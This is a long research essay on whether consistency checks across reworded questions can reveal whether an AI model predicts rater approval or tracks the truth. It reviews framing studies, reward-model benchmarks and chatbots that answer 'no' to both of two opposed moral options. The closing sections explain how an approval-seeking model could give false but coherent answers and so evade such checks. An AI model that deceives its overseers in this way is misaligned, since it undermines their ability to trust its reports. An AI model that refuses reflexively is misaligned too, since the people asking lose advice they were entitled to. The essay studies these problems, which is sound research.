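In *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021), AI alignment researcher Evan Hubinger sketched how the two policies might differ inside a model. He describes two programs that build the same picture of the world and draw the same conclusions from it. The honest program translates the question into a statement in its internal language, finds the answer among its conclusions, and translates that back into ordinary words. The other program treats the question as a string of characters and looks for a conclusion about what a human would say in response, without needing to understand the question.

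The honest program should translate two wordings with the same meaning into the same internal statement. The mimicking program keeps them as two different strings, and it might answer them differently because a person might. Hubinger used the sketch to study which program training would favour, not to propose a test, but it shows why changing the framing could distinguish the two programs.

### How framing changes people's verdicts

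The classic evidence on framing comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked 152 students to imagine a disease that would probably kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. The certain option was chosen by 72% of the students.

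Another 155 students read about the same programmes, described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. The second had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would. This time only 22% chose the certain option. Tversky and Kahneman observed the same reversal among university faculty and physicians, so expertise did not reliably prevent it.

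Real money didn't prevent such shifts either. In a later experiment, one participant in ten played for the prizes. The game had two stages, with a 25% chance of reaching the second, and participants had to decide beforehand whether they would then take a sure $30 or an 80% chance of $45. In this group, 74% chose the sure $30. Another group saw the same options described by their overall chances, 25% for $30 or 20% for $45, and only 42% chose the $30.

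Opinion polls show a similar effect. In 1941 Rugg compared answers to the questions of whether the United States should "allow" public speeches against democracy and whether it should "forbid" them. Far more people said no to allowing them than yes to forbidding them, according to Macmillan's textbook extract *It Depends How You Ask*. Experiments described in *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* suggest that the verb doesn't change people's attitudes, only how they translate them into a yes or a no. That distinction wouldn't matter to an approval predictor, because it is trained on the rater's verdict, not the attitude behind it.

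Some of these shifts may be reasonable. *The Framing Preference for Large and Increasing Components* recounts that people rate a course with a 60% success rate more highly than one with a 40% failure rate, although the two descriptions are true in the same circumstances. But a speaker who mentions failures may have a reason to, and a listener can fairly take that as a clue. *Replication Rate, Framing, and Format Affect Attitudes and Decisions about Science Claims* also raises the possibility that people read "60%" as "at least 60%". Someone who read the disease problem that way would expect at least 200 people to live in one version and at least 400 to die in the other, which are different predictions.

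The disease problem also describes its certain option incompletely, mentioning only the people who live or only those who die. Adding the missing outcome can enlarge, remove or reverse the framing effect. But a 2026 replication, *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, found that people's choices still shifted when both versions gave the full information.

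### Framing effects on forecasts

Raters have to decide whether someone else's answer is good, which is closer to judging a forecaster than to stating preferences about epidemics or free speech. Bagchi and Ince, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Observers expect forecasters to show high confidence* (2015), found that people think a forecaster who gives a team a 70% chance of winning is more confident and more trustworthy, and has done a deeper analysis, than one who gives it 30%. People also judge the 70% forecast more accurate. But the 30% forecast is just as bold, because it gives the other team a 70% chance.

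If raters of AI models share this habit, they will tend to prefer a high probability for whichever event the question mentions, whether that is the dam's safety or its failure. But Bagchi and Ince studied consumers judging forecasts about subjects such as games and share prices. Raters might treat safety differently, perhaps by preferring the more cautious answer to both questions.

Framing also affects the probabilities that people come up with themselves. *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, a 2025 replication study, compared wordings that suggested different numbers of possibilities. One wording of its weather question suggested two possibilities (the event would happen or it wouldn't), and the other suggested seven. On average, participants gave a 66% probability that the event would not happen with the first wording and 71% with the second. A business question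 in the study showed no such difference, so raters' sensitivity to framing probably varies by question.

The evidence is less settled for an event and its opposite. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (2026) notes that researchers have yet to establish how widely people break the negation rule. When people do break it, their two probabilities usually add up to less than 1. *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* reports an average sum of 0.916 from an earlier experiment. The dam example has the opposite error, since its probabilities add up to 1.3.

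The two results can both hold, because producing a forecast and approving of one are different tasks. If raters write sample answers for the model to imitate, their own probabilities matter, and the model's probabilities might add up to less than 1. If raters score the model's answers, their preference for high forecasts matters more, and the sum might exceed 1. An examiner therefore can't tell from general psychology whether the sum will be too high or too low, and would have to measure the effect on raters doing the same task as those who trained the model.

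### Which rater the model predicts

Feedback training usually involves many raters, so a model may learn what they approve of on average rather than what any one of them approves of. Averaging cancels out individual quirks but keeps effects that most people share, such as sensitivity to framing. In the disease experiment, a model that followed the majority would recommend the certain option when the outcomes were described as lives saved and the gamble when they were described as deaths.

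The model could also predict the judgments of an idealized rater, such as one who had thought carefully or seen both wordings side by side. That rater would notice that 0.7 and 0.6 can't both be right. A model that simulated such a rater coherently would pass the check, but its answers would still be only what a person would endorse.

A reward model usually sits between the raters and the main model and adds its own errors. It may have learned from too few examples to reproduce a subtle framing effect, or it may score two wordings differently for reasons no human shares. In the second case, training for high scores could make the main model contradict itself, but the contradictions would not match anything an examiner could measure in people.

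Raters may also be content with more than one answer. Suppose they would approve equally of any probability from 0.6 to 0.8 that the dam stays safe, and any from 0.2 to 0.6 that it fails. The consistent pair 0.7 and 0.3 would then earn as much approval as the inconsistent pair 0.7 and 0.6, so predicted approval would not favor the inconsistent pair. Framing forces a contradiction only when no consistent pair would earn full approval on both questions.

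### Why the questions go in separate conversations

People often correct an inconsistency once they can see it. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 students two decisions on the same page. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Of the students, 73% chose the sure gain and the risky loss.

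Only 3% chose the opposite combination, although it is strictly better. It gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, while the popular one gives the same chances of winning $240 and losing $760. When the researchers added up the figures and showed both combinations to 86 other people, all of them chose the better one.

A model that saw both dam questions together could make a similar correction and answer 0.7 and 0.3. Fluri and colleagues avoid this by questioning separate copies of a model in parallel. An examiner also has to make sure the model has no memory of earlier conversations, since it could use its first answer to choose its second.

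Even in separate conversations, a model can generate the related question itself. Fluri and colleagues' negation prompt told GPT-4 to write down the opposite of each question and then answer both. This cut large violations by nearly three quarters, although the examiner had never shown GPT-4 the two questions together. A model that predicted a consistency check might do the same without instructions.

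### When a goodness-tracker contradicts itself

The weakest premise is that framing makes no difference to a goodness-tracker. A model can aim to give good answers and still reason badly. For example, a goodness-tracker might estimate a 62% chance that the dam will stay safe, but mistakenly give the same number when asked for the chance that it will fail. Its answers would then add up to 1.24 instead of 1, which is nearly as bad as the approval predictor's 1.3.

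GPT-3.5-turbo made mistakes of this kind. Fluri and colleagues attribute GPT-4's contradictions to faults in its reasoning and its picture of the world, and are almost certain that hidden goals played no part. That seems right, given how often the models misread "not" and how much GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo. But it also means that such faults could explain every contradiction in their forecasting tests, so we can infer little from the contradictions alone about what feedback training had taught the models.

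A goodness-tracker might not have a single stored estimate either. In Hubinger's sketch, the model reaches its conclusions before putting them into words, but a real model may work out its estimate afresh in every conversation. The word "safe" could lead it to think about the strength of the concrete, while the word "fail" could lead it to think about past disasters. It would then arrive at different estimates and report each one honestly.

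The model could also treat the wording of a question as evidence, as a human listener might. An engineer who asks whether a dam will fail, rather than whether it will stay safe, may know of a crack that the documents don't mention, so a sensible forecaster would lower their estimate that the dam will stay safe. The examiner could remove this reason for giving different answers by telling the model that a coin toss decided the wording.

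In *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, Hubinger identifies a further complication, which is that the simplest way for the honest program to translate between its internal language and ours may be to reuse the model's representation of how humans think. If that representation includes human biases, the translation could copy the mistakes too, and the supposedly honest program would give the same answers as the mimic. Its contradictions would then follow the human pattern even though no part of it was optimizing for approval.

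### Does a contradiction suggest lying?

Fluri and colleagues expect contradictions to become rarer as models improve, but also to become a better sign of lying. Suppose we start out thinking a model is equally likely to be an approval predictor or a goodness-tracker. If approval predictors contradict themselves on 30% of question pairs, and goodness-trackers do so on 20% because they reason poorly, a contradiction on one pair raises the chance that the model is an approval predictor from 50% to 60%. If better reasoning cuts the goodness-trackers' rate to 1% while the approval predictors' rate stays at 30%, one contradiction raises that chance from 50% to 97%.

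These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for either policy. The calculation also assumes that only models that track goodness become more consistent. If approval predictors also learn to avoid contradictions and their rate falls to 1%, finding a contradiction leaves the chance that the model is an approval predictor at 50%.

Hubinger objects to behavioural tests of alignment because of this possibility. In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023), he argues that checking a model for deception means "going up against a highly capable adversary that is attempting to evade detection". Preventing deception from arising may not involve such an adversary, so it could be easier than detecting it afterwards.

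He is less worried about tests of ability. A developer can train a model directly on a task, and a model that hides its skill will score badly until it stops. But a model that pretends to be well-intentioned already scores well, so the same training does not push it to change. FAR AI's *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* likewise concludes that anyone who relies on tests of alignment has to trust that models cannot game them.

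Hubinger proposes that evaluators also ask whether developers understand what kind of model they have trained and why it turned out that way. He fears that if passing behavioural tests became the accepted standard of safety, it could be nearly impossible to get companies to do more. But he admits that nobody yet knows how to measure such understanding. He also still sees a use for behavioural tests, especially in finding the first deceptive model so that researchers can study it.

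Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* gives a reason to keep looking for contradictions. Outsiders have difficulty assessing evidence from inside a model, so the evidence that convinces them a model is misaligned must rest at least partly on what the model does. Two answers that cannot both be true are unusually easy to show to a regulator or a company's board, although they would be evidence of an error rather than a motive.

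Fluri and colleagues and Hubinger can both be right, because one concern is what it means to find a contradiction and the other is what it means to find none. If a model that reasons almost perfectly contradicts itself, an ordinary mistake is an unlikely explanation. The absence of contradictions is informative only if the model isn't hiding them. Suppose a goodness-tracker contradicts itself on 1% of pairs and an approval predictor on 30%. The goodness-tracker then has an 82% chance of passing twenty unrelated pairs in a row, while the approval predictor has less than one chance in a thousand. If the approval predictor has also reduced its rate to 1%, the examiner can't infer from twenty passes which policy the model follows.

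Hubinger's objection applies fully to a model that anticipates the consistency check and prepares for it. The simplest approval predictor isn't an adversary in his sense. It answers each question the way people would endorse, without trying to hide that it does so, and it may not even be lying if lying requires an intention to mislead.

### Contradictions that follow the raters

A contradiction alone is weak evidence that a model predicts approval, because too many other things can cause one. Asking more questions doesn't solve this problem. An examiner who finds contradictions in 20% of a thousand pairs knows the rate fairly precisely, but would also need to know how well the model reasons to tell whether that rate is too high for a model that tracks goodness.

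The direction of the contradictions is more informative. Suppose tests on raters show that they prefer high forecasts for whichever event the question mentions. An approval predictor's answers to a question and its negation should then tend to add up to more than 1. If a goodness-tracker's mistakes were equally likely to push the sum either way, the chance that at least 18 of 20 contradictory pairs would add up to more than 1 is about one in 5,000, however often it makes mistakes.

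Reasoning mistakes can also push the sums consistently in one direction. If a model mistakenly gives the probability that a design will stay safe in answer to both questions, its answers will always add up to 1.24 for designs it considers 62% safe. The examiner can separate the two explanations by including designs that are probably unsafe. For a design with a 20% chance of staying safe, the same mistake gives 0.2 and 0.2, which add up to 0.4, while a preference for high forecasts would still push the sum above 1. The examiner can also include questions on which raters show no framing effect, since a model that predicts approval should be more consistent there.

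A close match between the model's contradictions and the raters' would not prove that the model predicts approval. Language models may pick up human framing effects when they learn to predict text, before feedback training begins. A model with those effects would contradict itself in the same direction as the raters even if it tracked what is good rather than what raters approve of. The evidence that a model predicts approval would be stronger if the effects appeared only after feedback training, or grew during it.

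## Whether feedback-trained models inherit their raters' framing effects

A model can contradict itself in the same way as people for at least three reasons. It may have learned human framing effects by imitating human text in pretraining. It may have learned them by predicting raters' approval in feedback training. Or its answers may depend on surface details, such as spelling or the order of the options, and resemble human answers only by coincidence. The three explanations lead to different predictions.

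| | Imitation of human text | Prediction of raters' approval | Sensitivity to surface form |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the effect appears | Before feedback training | During feedback training | At any stage |
| Whom the model resembles | People answering the question | Raters judging an answer | Nobody in particular |
| Changes that people ignore, such as typos | Little effect | Little effect | Possibly a large effect |
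| Questions that raters can check | Effect remains | Effect mostly disappears | Effect remains |

More than one explanation can be true of the same model. A model may also shift toward an opinion that the user has stated, but this differs from a framing effect because the opinion gives the model information about which answer would please the user.

### Reward models under rewording

Because reward models predict approval, any framing effects that pass from raters to models should show up there first.

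In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested ten leading public reward models of late 2024. They started from RewardBench, a standard test in which each item has a prompt and two responses, and the reward model has to score the better one higher. They altered the items in 28 ways that shouldn't affect which response is better. In the paraphrase test, a language model reworded the prompt and both responses.

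Paraphrasing lowered the share of correct rankings by 8 to 16 percentage points in seven reward models of very different sizes. The largest drop was from 91% to 75%. Accuracy doesn't show exactly how many rankings changed, because rewording can also turn a wrong ranking into a right one. In the model with the largest drop, between 16% and 34% of rankings changed. The maximum would require all of the 9% that were wrong to become right and 25% to go from right to wrong.

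The table shows how accuracy changed for three of the reward models.

| Change to the test items | Skywork Reward 8B | InternLM2 20B | Skywork Critic 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 91% to 75% | 88% to 80% | 92% to 82% |
| One wrong letter in 30% of words | 91% to 85% | 88% to 78% | 92% to 89% |
| Look-alike letters from other alphabets | 90% to 59% | 88% to 53% | 92% to 59% |
| Answer formats swapped (maths) | 95% to 73% | 94% to 95% | 97% to 83% |
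| "Bad" written beside correct code, "good" beside incorrect code | 93% to 22% | 96% to 56% | 99% to 42% |

Raters can't have caused the errors with look-alike letters. A Cyrillic "е" looks the same on screen as a Latin "e", so no rater could have reacted to the difference. Eight of the reward models still lost between 20 and 39 points on text with these letters. At least some of the models' sensitivity must therefore come from surface form.

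The maths errors have a different cause. In RewardBench, the final answer is always in a box in the correct solution and under a heading in the incorrect one. Some of the reward models had apparently learned to favour boxed answers. With the comments added to the code, eight of the ten reward models preferred the incorrect program more often than the correct one. This result is harder to interpret, because a rater who couldn't follow a program might also believe a comment calling it bad.

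The paraphrase results don't isolate the effect of a question's framing, because Wu and colleagues reworded the answers as well as the questions. They also couldn't guarantee that every paraphrase kept the original meaning, though those they checked looked reasonable. The test items all have a recognised better answer, so the results provide little evidence about cases where raters can't tell which answer is better.

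Developers can train reward models to be less sensitive to wording. For each prompt x and response y with a target score s, Wu and colleagues produced a paraphrase y′ of the response and trained a reward model r to minimise

(r(x, y) − s)² + 10(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²

The second term penalises the reward model for scoring the response and its paraphrase differently. On ordinary chat items, this reduced the accuracy lost to paraphrasing from 5.0 to 1.4 percentage points, and the average loss over all alterations from 15.3 to 7.9. On the harder chat items, it barely changed the loss from paraphrasing (6.6 to 6.4). *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) used the same benchmark to compare three ways of training reward models.

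Such a penalty would not necessarily remove a framing effect that comes from the raters, because it compares different wordings of one answer to the same question. A reward model could learn the raters' inconsistent preferences between questions about the dam's safety and questions about its failure, and still score every paraphrase of each answer consistently.

### Survey questions that sway people

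Researchers can test whether a model's sensitivity follows the human pattern by using rewordings whose effects on people they already know. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, took five from research on opinion surveys:

- asking people whether they agree with a statement, which makes them more likely to endorse it
- asking whether to "forbid" something instead of "not allow" it
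- reversing the order of the options, since people tend to pick those near the top of a written list
- adding a "don't know" option, which draws people away from the middle one
- removing the middle option, which pushes people toward mild agreement or disagreement

They also used three changes that don't affect people's answers, all typos or scrambled letters. Applying these changes to questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans produced 2,578 pairs of questions. Each of nine models answered each question 50 times.

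None of the models shifted in the human direction on all five rewordings, and all of them reacted to typos or scrambled letters. The largest Llama 2 model, in its pretrained form before any feedback training, was the most human-like, but on three of the five types of question it still reacted to changes that people ignore.

Meta released each of the three sizes of Llama 2 as both a pretrained model and a chat model with added feedback training, so the models can be compared before and after that training. The chat models generally reacted less to the rewordings that sway people, especially those involving "agree" and "forbid". Removing the middle option was an exception, and shifted most of the feedback-trained models more in the human direction. Typos and scrambled letters usually affected the chat models more. They significantly changed the answers of both versions in 29 comparisons, and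 the chat model changed more in 23 of these. The average effect on the chat models was 81% larger.

Llama 2's chat models mostly answered less like human survey respondents than its base models did, which suggests that feedback training did not teach them to answer that way. The comparison is limited because Tjuatja and colleagues inferred the human pattern from earlier studies rather than asking people the same questions. It also doesn't isolate the effect of feedback, since the chat models had learned from sample conversations too. A version of Llama 2 fine-tuned only on sample instructions showed no clear effect, but its training data was different.

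A larger problem is that survey respondents give their own answers, whereas raters judge a model's. Someone reluctant to "forbid" a speech may still approve of a model's answer that the government should forbid it, if the answer gives good reasons. Llama 2's chat models may therefore have moved closer to what raters approve of and further from how people answer surveys.

### Answering "no" to both questions

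Humans do not show the best-known contradiction in chatbots' moral advice. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone who is on an important call while their roommate has a serious problem. A chatbot may answer "no" when asked whether to leave the call and help, and "no" again when asked whether to stay on the call and not help.

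*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared people with four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5). In the first study, a representative sample of 285 Americans and the models responded to 22 dilemmas. Two further studies with 474 and 491 participants added reworded questions and everyday dilemmas from Reddit. Unlike the participants, most of the models tended to answer "no" regardless of how the question was worded. The models also had a stronger preference than the participants for doing nothing over acting, known as *omission bias*.

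The omission bias fits approval prediction better than the bias toward "no", because people lean the same way. Approval prediction could also explain why the bias is stronger in models than in people. If 60% of raters prefer advice to do nothing, a model that always gives the more popular advice will recommend doing nothing every time. But any training that makes a model more decisive could exaggerate an existing leaning in the same way. A model can also prefer inaction without contradicting itself, as long as it does so however someone words the question.

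In a fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without *fine-tuning*, the further training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot. According to PsyPost, the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 showed both biases, while the pretrained version and Centaur, a third version trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, showed neither.

This is direct evidence that a model can develop a tendency to contradict itself after pretraining. It doesn't show that feedback caused the tendency, because fine-tuning for chat usually combines feedback training with training on sample conversations. Cheung and colleagues conclude only that fine-tuning is the likely source. The result is compatible with the Llama 2 findings, in which chat training weakened several human framing effects but strengthened reactions that people don't have.

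Approval prediction could also explain the bias toward "no". Raters might prefer cautious advice from a chatbot and see "no" as the cautious answer to both questions. A model that predicts their approval would then answer "no" to both and contradict itself, even though the raters themselves would not. Testing this would require asking raters to judge both answers, which none of the four studies did.

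### The same test on newer models

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026), a follow-up study, suggests that the bias toward "no" combined several effects. A model that answers "no" might disapprove of the proposal, favour the word "no", or favour whichever option comes last. The study separated these possibilities in ten newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, using 20 dilemmas and 1.35 million answers.

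Huang asked each model whether it approved of a course of action and, in separate conversations, whether it opposed it. The basic score is the chance that the model endorses the action when that takes a "yes", minus the chance when that takes a "no". A consistent model scores 0, one that always answers "no" scores −1, and one that always answers "yes" scores +1. Huang then reversed the printed order of the two options:

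- with "yes" first, score = word effect + position effect
- with "no" first, score = word effect − position effect

The average of the two scores is therefore the effect of the word, and half their difference is the effect of its position. Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 when "yes" came first, of which −0.70 came from the word and −0.21 from its position. With "no" first, the score would be −0.49.

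Huang also replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B, and varied the letter and position assigned to each answer. Any remaining preference is for affirming or rejecting what the question proposes, rather than for the word itself. The table shows results for three models answering without reasoning.

| Model | Score with "yes" first | Word effect | Position effect | Preference for affirming (A/B labels) |
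|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

The estimates for the two Claude models are less complete because Huang could not decode all of their answers, but they suggest that neither model generally preferred to reject proposals. Both favoured the word "no" and the option printed last. If they had learned that raters like cautious advice, they should have given the same advice when it was labelled B, so the surface form of the questions explains their contradictions better. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, likewise found models highly sensitive to changes as small as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)".

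GPT-5.6 Luna shows the opposite pattern. It looks nearly consistent when the options are "yes" and "no", but with neutral labels it tends to affirm whatever the question proposes. A bias toward the word "no" may have hidden this tendency in the first test. An examiner who used only the yes-or-no version would therefore have passed Luna and failed Sonnet 4.5. The tendency to affirm persisted when Huang used other labels, such as numbers and symbols, so it doesn't depend on one particular word. It resembles the human tendency to agree with statements, and either imitation or approval prediction could have produced it.

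The direction of the effects also varies too much for raters to be a simple explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaned strongly toward "no", while its successor Sonnet 5 leaned more strongly toward "yes" than any other model in the study. If both models inherited their preference from raters, then the raters' preferences, or how Anthropic used them, must have changed greatly between the two. Nobody outside the company can rule that out, but sensitivity to surface form could explain the effects without such a change.

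Reasoning reduced some of these effects but did not remove them all. It moved Sonnet 4.5's score 0.70 closer to zero. Luna's preference for affirming fell from 0.42 at its lowest reasoning setting to 0.22 at its highest, but its yes-or-no score stayed about the same.

### Framing matters most when a model is undecided

A small framing effect may only mean that the model finds the questions easy. Huang describes the chance that a model endorses an action with the formula

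p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ ± m)/s))

Here θ is the model's own view of the action, from −1 to 1, and m is how much the framing shifts its answer. The sign before m depends on the framing. A small s means that the model switches from one answer to the other over a narrow range of views.

Suppose m is 0.2 and s is 0.1. If the model is undecided (θ = 0), it endorses the action 88% of the time under one framing and 12% under the other. If it clearly favours the action (θ = 0.5), it endorses it more than 99% of the time under one framing and 95% under the other. The framing effect is equally strong in both cases, but the endorsement rates differ by 76 percentage points when the model is undecided and by about 5 when it clearly favours the action.

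The formula helps distinguish models with similar scores. When GPT-5.4-mini answered without reasoning, the word "yes" or "no" had almost no effect on it, even though 17 of the 18 dilemmas in the main analysis were close calls for it. It therefore seems to resist this kind of framing. Gemini 3 Flash also scored near zero, but only three dilemmas were close calls for it, and according to the formula, its low score comes from two large effects that offset each other. With so few dilemmas, these estimates are rough.

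People are also less affected by wording when they are sure of their opinions. Tjuatja and colleagues did not find this pattern in the 2023 models, which were less likely to react to reworded survey questions when they were uncertain. The newer models Huang tested look more human in this respect. But the two results may not conflict, because Huang measured how close each model was to indifference between two actions, while Tjuatja and colleagues measured how widely a model's answers varied.

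Asking for a number also seems to avoid much of the pull toward one word. Huang had the models rate how acceptable each action was in 24 ways, varying the scale, the wording and which end of the scale was good. On a scale from −1 to 1, a model's rating of an action typically varied by about 0.14 across these versions, compared with yes-or-no scores as far from zero as 0.91. Consistency checks on forecasts ask for probabilities, so this pull probably affects them less than it affects yes-or-no questions.

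### Whether pretraining or fine-tuning is the source

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) argue that models acquire their cognitive biases mainly in pretraining, which is nearly the opposite of what Cheung and colleagues conclude. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on each of two collections of instructions with sample answers. They repeated this three times with different random settings and scored every resulting model on 32 biases, including framing effects.

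If the biases came from the sample answers, models fine-tuned on the same collection should have similar scores. If they came from pretraining, models that started from the same pretrained model should. The results fit the second prediction better. Across all 32 biases, models that shared a starting point were about 11% closer to one another than to the rest, compared with about 4% for models that shared a collection. Two other pretrained models, Llama 2 and Mistral, showed the same pattern. The groups overlap heavily, though, so we could not predict a model's biases very precisely from its pretraining.

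The biases were not always visible before fine-tuning. *Belief bias*, for example, is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows. For valid arguments, both pretrained models scored close to zero on a scale from −1 to 1. After fine-tuning, T5 scored 0.50 in the human direction and OLMo scored 0.32 in the opposite direction. When the researchers swapped the two collections, most versions of each model stayed biased in the same direction. Pretraining seems to have set the direction of each model's bias, and fine-tuning made it visible.

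Cheung et al. and Itzhak et al. can therefore both be right, because a bias may appear only after fine-tuning and still depend on something the model learned earlier. A framing effect that appears or grows during feedback training is thus weaker evidence of approval prediction than it seems, since the training may only have brought out a tendency the model had already learned from human text.

Itzhak and colleagues did not use raters' judgments in any of their fine-tuning. Their experiment shows that a model can develop new biases without feedback training, but not what feedback training would add.

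### Which explanation fits best

Sensitivity to surface form has the strongest support of the three explanations. It alone explains why reward models misjudge look-alike letters, why chat models react more strongly to typos than their pretrained versions do, and why Claude Sonnet 4.5 favours the word "no" but not an equivalent answer with another label. Imitation has some support, because the pretrained Llama 2 model was the most human-like in the survey experiment and pretraining had a lasting influence on T5 and OLMo.

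The case for approval prediction is weaker, partly because none of these studies measured which answers a model's own raters would endorse under each framing. Without that measurement, a researcher can't tell whether a chatbot that answers "no" twice has learned the raters' preferences or departed from them. The comparisons of models before and after fine-tuning also don't separate the effects of feedback training from those of the other training that usually comes with it.

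None of the studies measured the effect on questions that raters cannot judge, either, where a model that predicts approval should differ most from one that tracks how good an answer is. RewardBench uses answers that people can rank. Survey questions and moral dilemmas may have no agreed answer, but most people still have opinions about them, which limits how much the wording can sway their judgment. Framing might matter much more for a dam design or a two-hundred-page proof than it did in any of these experiments.

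## Whether a capable approval-seeker could stay consistent

An approval predictor contradicts itself because its raters endorse answers that contradict each other. But raters and developers also dislike contradictions when they notice them, so a contradiction can reduce a model's approval. A *capable approval-seeker* is an approval predictor that, when predicting how raters will receive an answer, takes into account that someone may compare it with the model's other answers. If such a model could give answers that raters would endorse and keep them all consistent, a consistency check could not distinguish it from a goodness-tracker.

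### Why false answers need patching

True statements never contradict one another, so a model that reports only truths has nothing to reconcile. A false statement usually conflicts with some true ones, and whoever makes it may have to change other answers to match. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies* (2008) gives the example of a man who falsely claims he was on a business trip. When someone asks what the trip was about, he says it was a confidential negotiation with a major client. The other person is pleased that he has such important work and offers to thank his boss, so the man has to add that the boss is out of the office.

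Liars can only prepare for the contradictions they foresee. Yudkowsky imagines showing a geologist a pebble and lying about which beach it came from. The pebble might be the wrong kind of rock for that beach, or not worn enough, and someone who knows little geology wouldn't know what to disguise.

In the same way, a model that believes a dam is weak but calls it safe must also give answers consistent with that claim about leaks, repair costs, insurance and whether the town downstream needs an evacuation plan. Ten answers make 45 pairs that could conflict, and a hundred answers make 4,950. A goodness-tracker that derives every answer from one picture of the dam doesn't need to check each pair for conflicts, because its answers already fit together.

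Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) make a related argument about computation in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, which looks for ways to train a model to report what it knows even where people can't check. They point out that a simple approval predictor handles each situation separately and does nothing to keep its answers consistent across situations. If developers compared randomly chosen sets of answers and penalised contradictions, the model might have to consider an enormous number of other situations before answering, and answering honestly could then take less computation.

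Yudkowsky doesn't claim that every lie spreads like this, and some lies have few consequences that anyone could check. One reader of the essay commented that if an AI falsely denied having acquired a goal that involved destroying humanity, nothing would expose the lie until the AI acted on the goal. Yudkowsky's follow-up, *Dark Side Epistemology*, reports that another reader, a geologist, undermined the pebble example by pointing out that most pebbles in driveways come from beaches. If someone picked up a pebble in a driveway and claimed to have found it on a beach, a geologist couldn't tell, so the lie would need no patching.

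### Answering for one imagined rater

The patching argument assumes that a model invents its false answers one at a time. It wouldn't need to patch anything if all its answers came from a single coherent set of beliefs that wasn't its own.

Christiano and colleagues call a model of this kind a *human simulator*. It works out what a person would observe, what they would conclude, and how they would answer. In the simplest version, the imagined person reasons perfectly but has only a human's knowledge of the world.

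To write this down, let s be a complete description of how things might be, and o what the raters observe. The imagined rater starts with a probability P(s) for every possible description. On observing o, the rater discards the descriptions that don't fit and rescales the rest, which gives the probabilities P(s | o). The two policies then answer a question q as follows:

- approval predictor: Answer(q, P(s | o))
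- goodness-tracker: Answer(q, c(P\*))

Here "Answer" looks up the probability of whatever the question is about, P\* is the model's own set of probabilities, and c translates those probabilities into human terms.

Suppose raters can see that the pressure gauges at the base of a dam read normal. They believe that out of 1,000 such dams, 100 have a crack, 100 have gauges stuck at normal, and 10 have both. A crack causes an abnormal reading unless the gauges are stuck. The imagined rater reasons in three steps:

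1. Before anyone looks at the gauges, 810 of the dams are sound with working gauges, 90 are sound with stuck gauges, 90 are cracked with working gauges, and 10 are cracked with stuck gauges.
2. A normal reading rules out the 90 cracked dams with working gauges, which leaves 910.
3. The answer to every question is a share of those 910 dams. For example, 900 of them are sound, so the chance that this dam is sound is 98.9%.

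The raters overlooked that the readings didn't change when the water level rose, but the model detected it. The model assigns a 95% probability to the gauges being stuck and, if they are, an 80% probability to a crack. The table lists the answers it would give under each policy.

| Question | Approval predictor | Goodness-tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Is the dam sound? | 98.9% | 24% |
| Is the dam cracked? | 1.1% | 76% |
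| Are the gauges stuck? | 11% | 95% |
| If the gauges are stuck, is the dam cracked? | 10% | 80% |
| Are the gauges stuck and the dam cracked? | 1.1% | 76% |

Both columns obey the laws of probability. In each, the first two answers add up to 100%, and multiplying the third by the fourth gives the fifth. Yet the dam is almost certainly sound according to one model and probably cracked according to the other.

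Changing the wording won't expose the approval predictor either. "Is the dam sound?" and "Is the dam free of cracks?" pick out the same 900 dams, so they get the same answer. The predictor's probabilities are coherent, so the arbitrage metric is zero, and an examiner could keep asking about this dam without finding a contradiction.

The approval predictor is wrong only where the observations are misleading. If the gauges were working, a normal reading would mean the dam was sound, and both models would give that answer. For the dam with stuck gauges, raters who trust the reading would mark down the honest answer of 24%.

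This is a strong reply to Yudkowsky's argument. An approval-seeker that says the dam is sound will also say everything that follows from that, because the rater it imagines already believes those consequences. A gauge that doesn't respond to the water would expose the claim, but the raters have overlooked it.

Real raters are less coherent than the imagined rater, but penalties for contradictions favor a model that predicts the imagined rater instead. A capable approval-seeker could stay consistent this way, but this doesn't show that feedback training would produce one.

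### Giving the raters more to go on

Developers could give raters better information, for example by installing a second set of gauges hidden from the model. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge") explains why this might not be enough. The model may guess that the extra gauges exist, predict what they will show, and answer as a person who had seen all the readings would.

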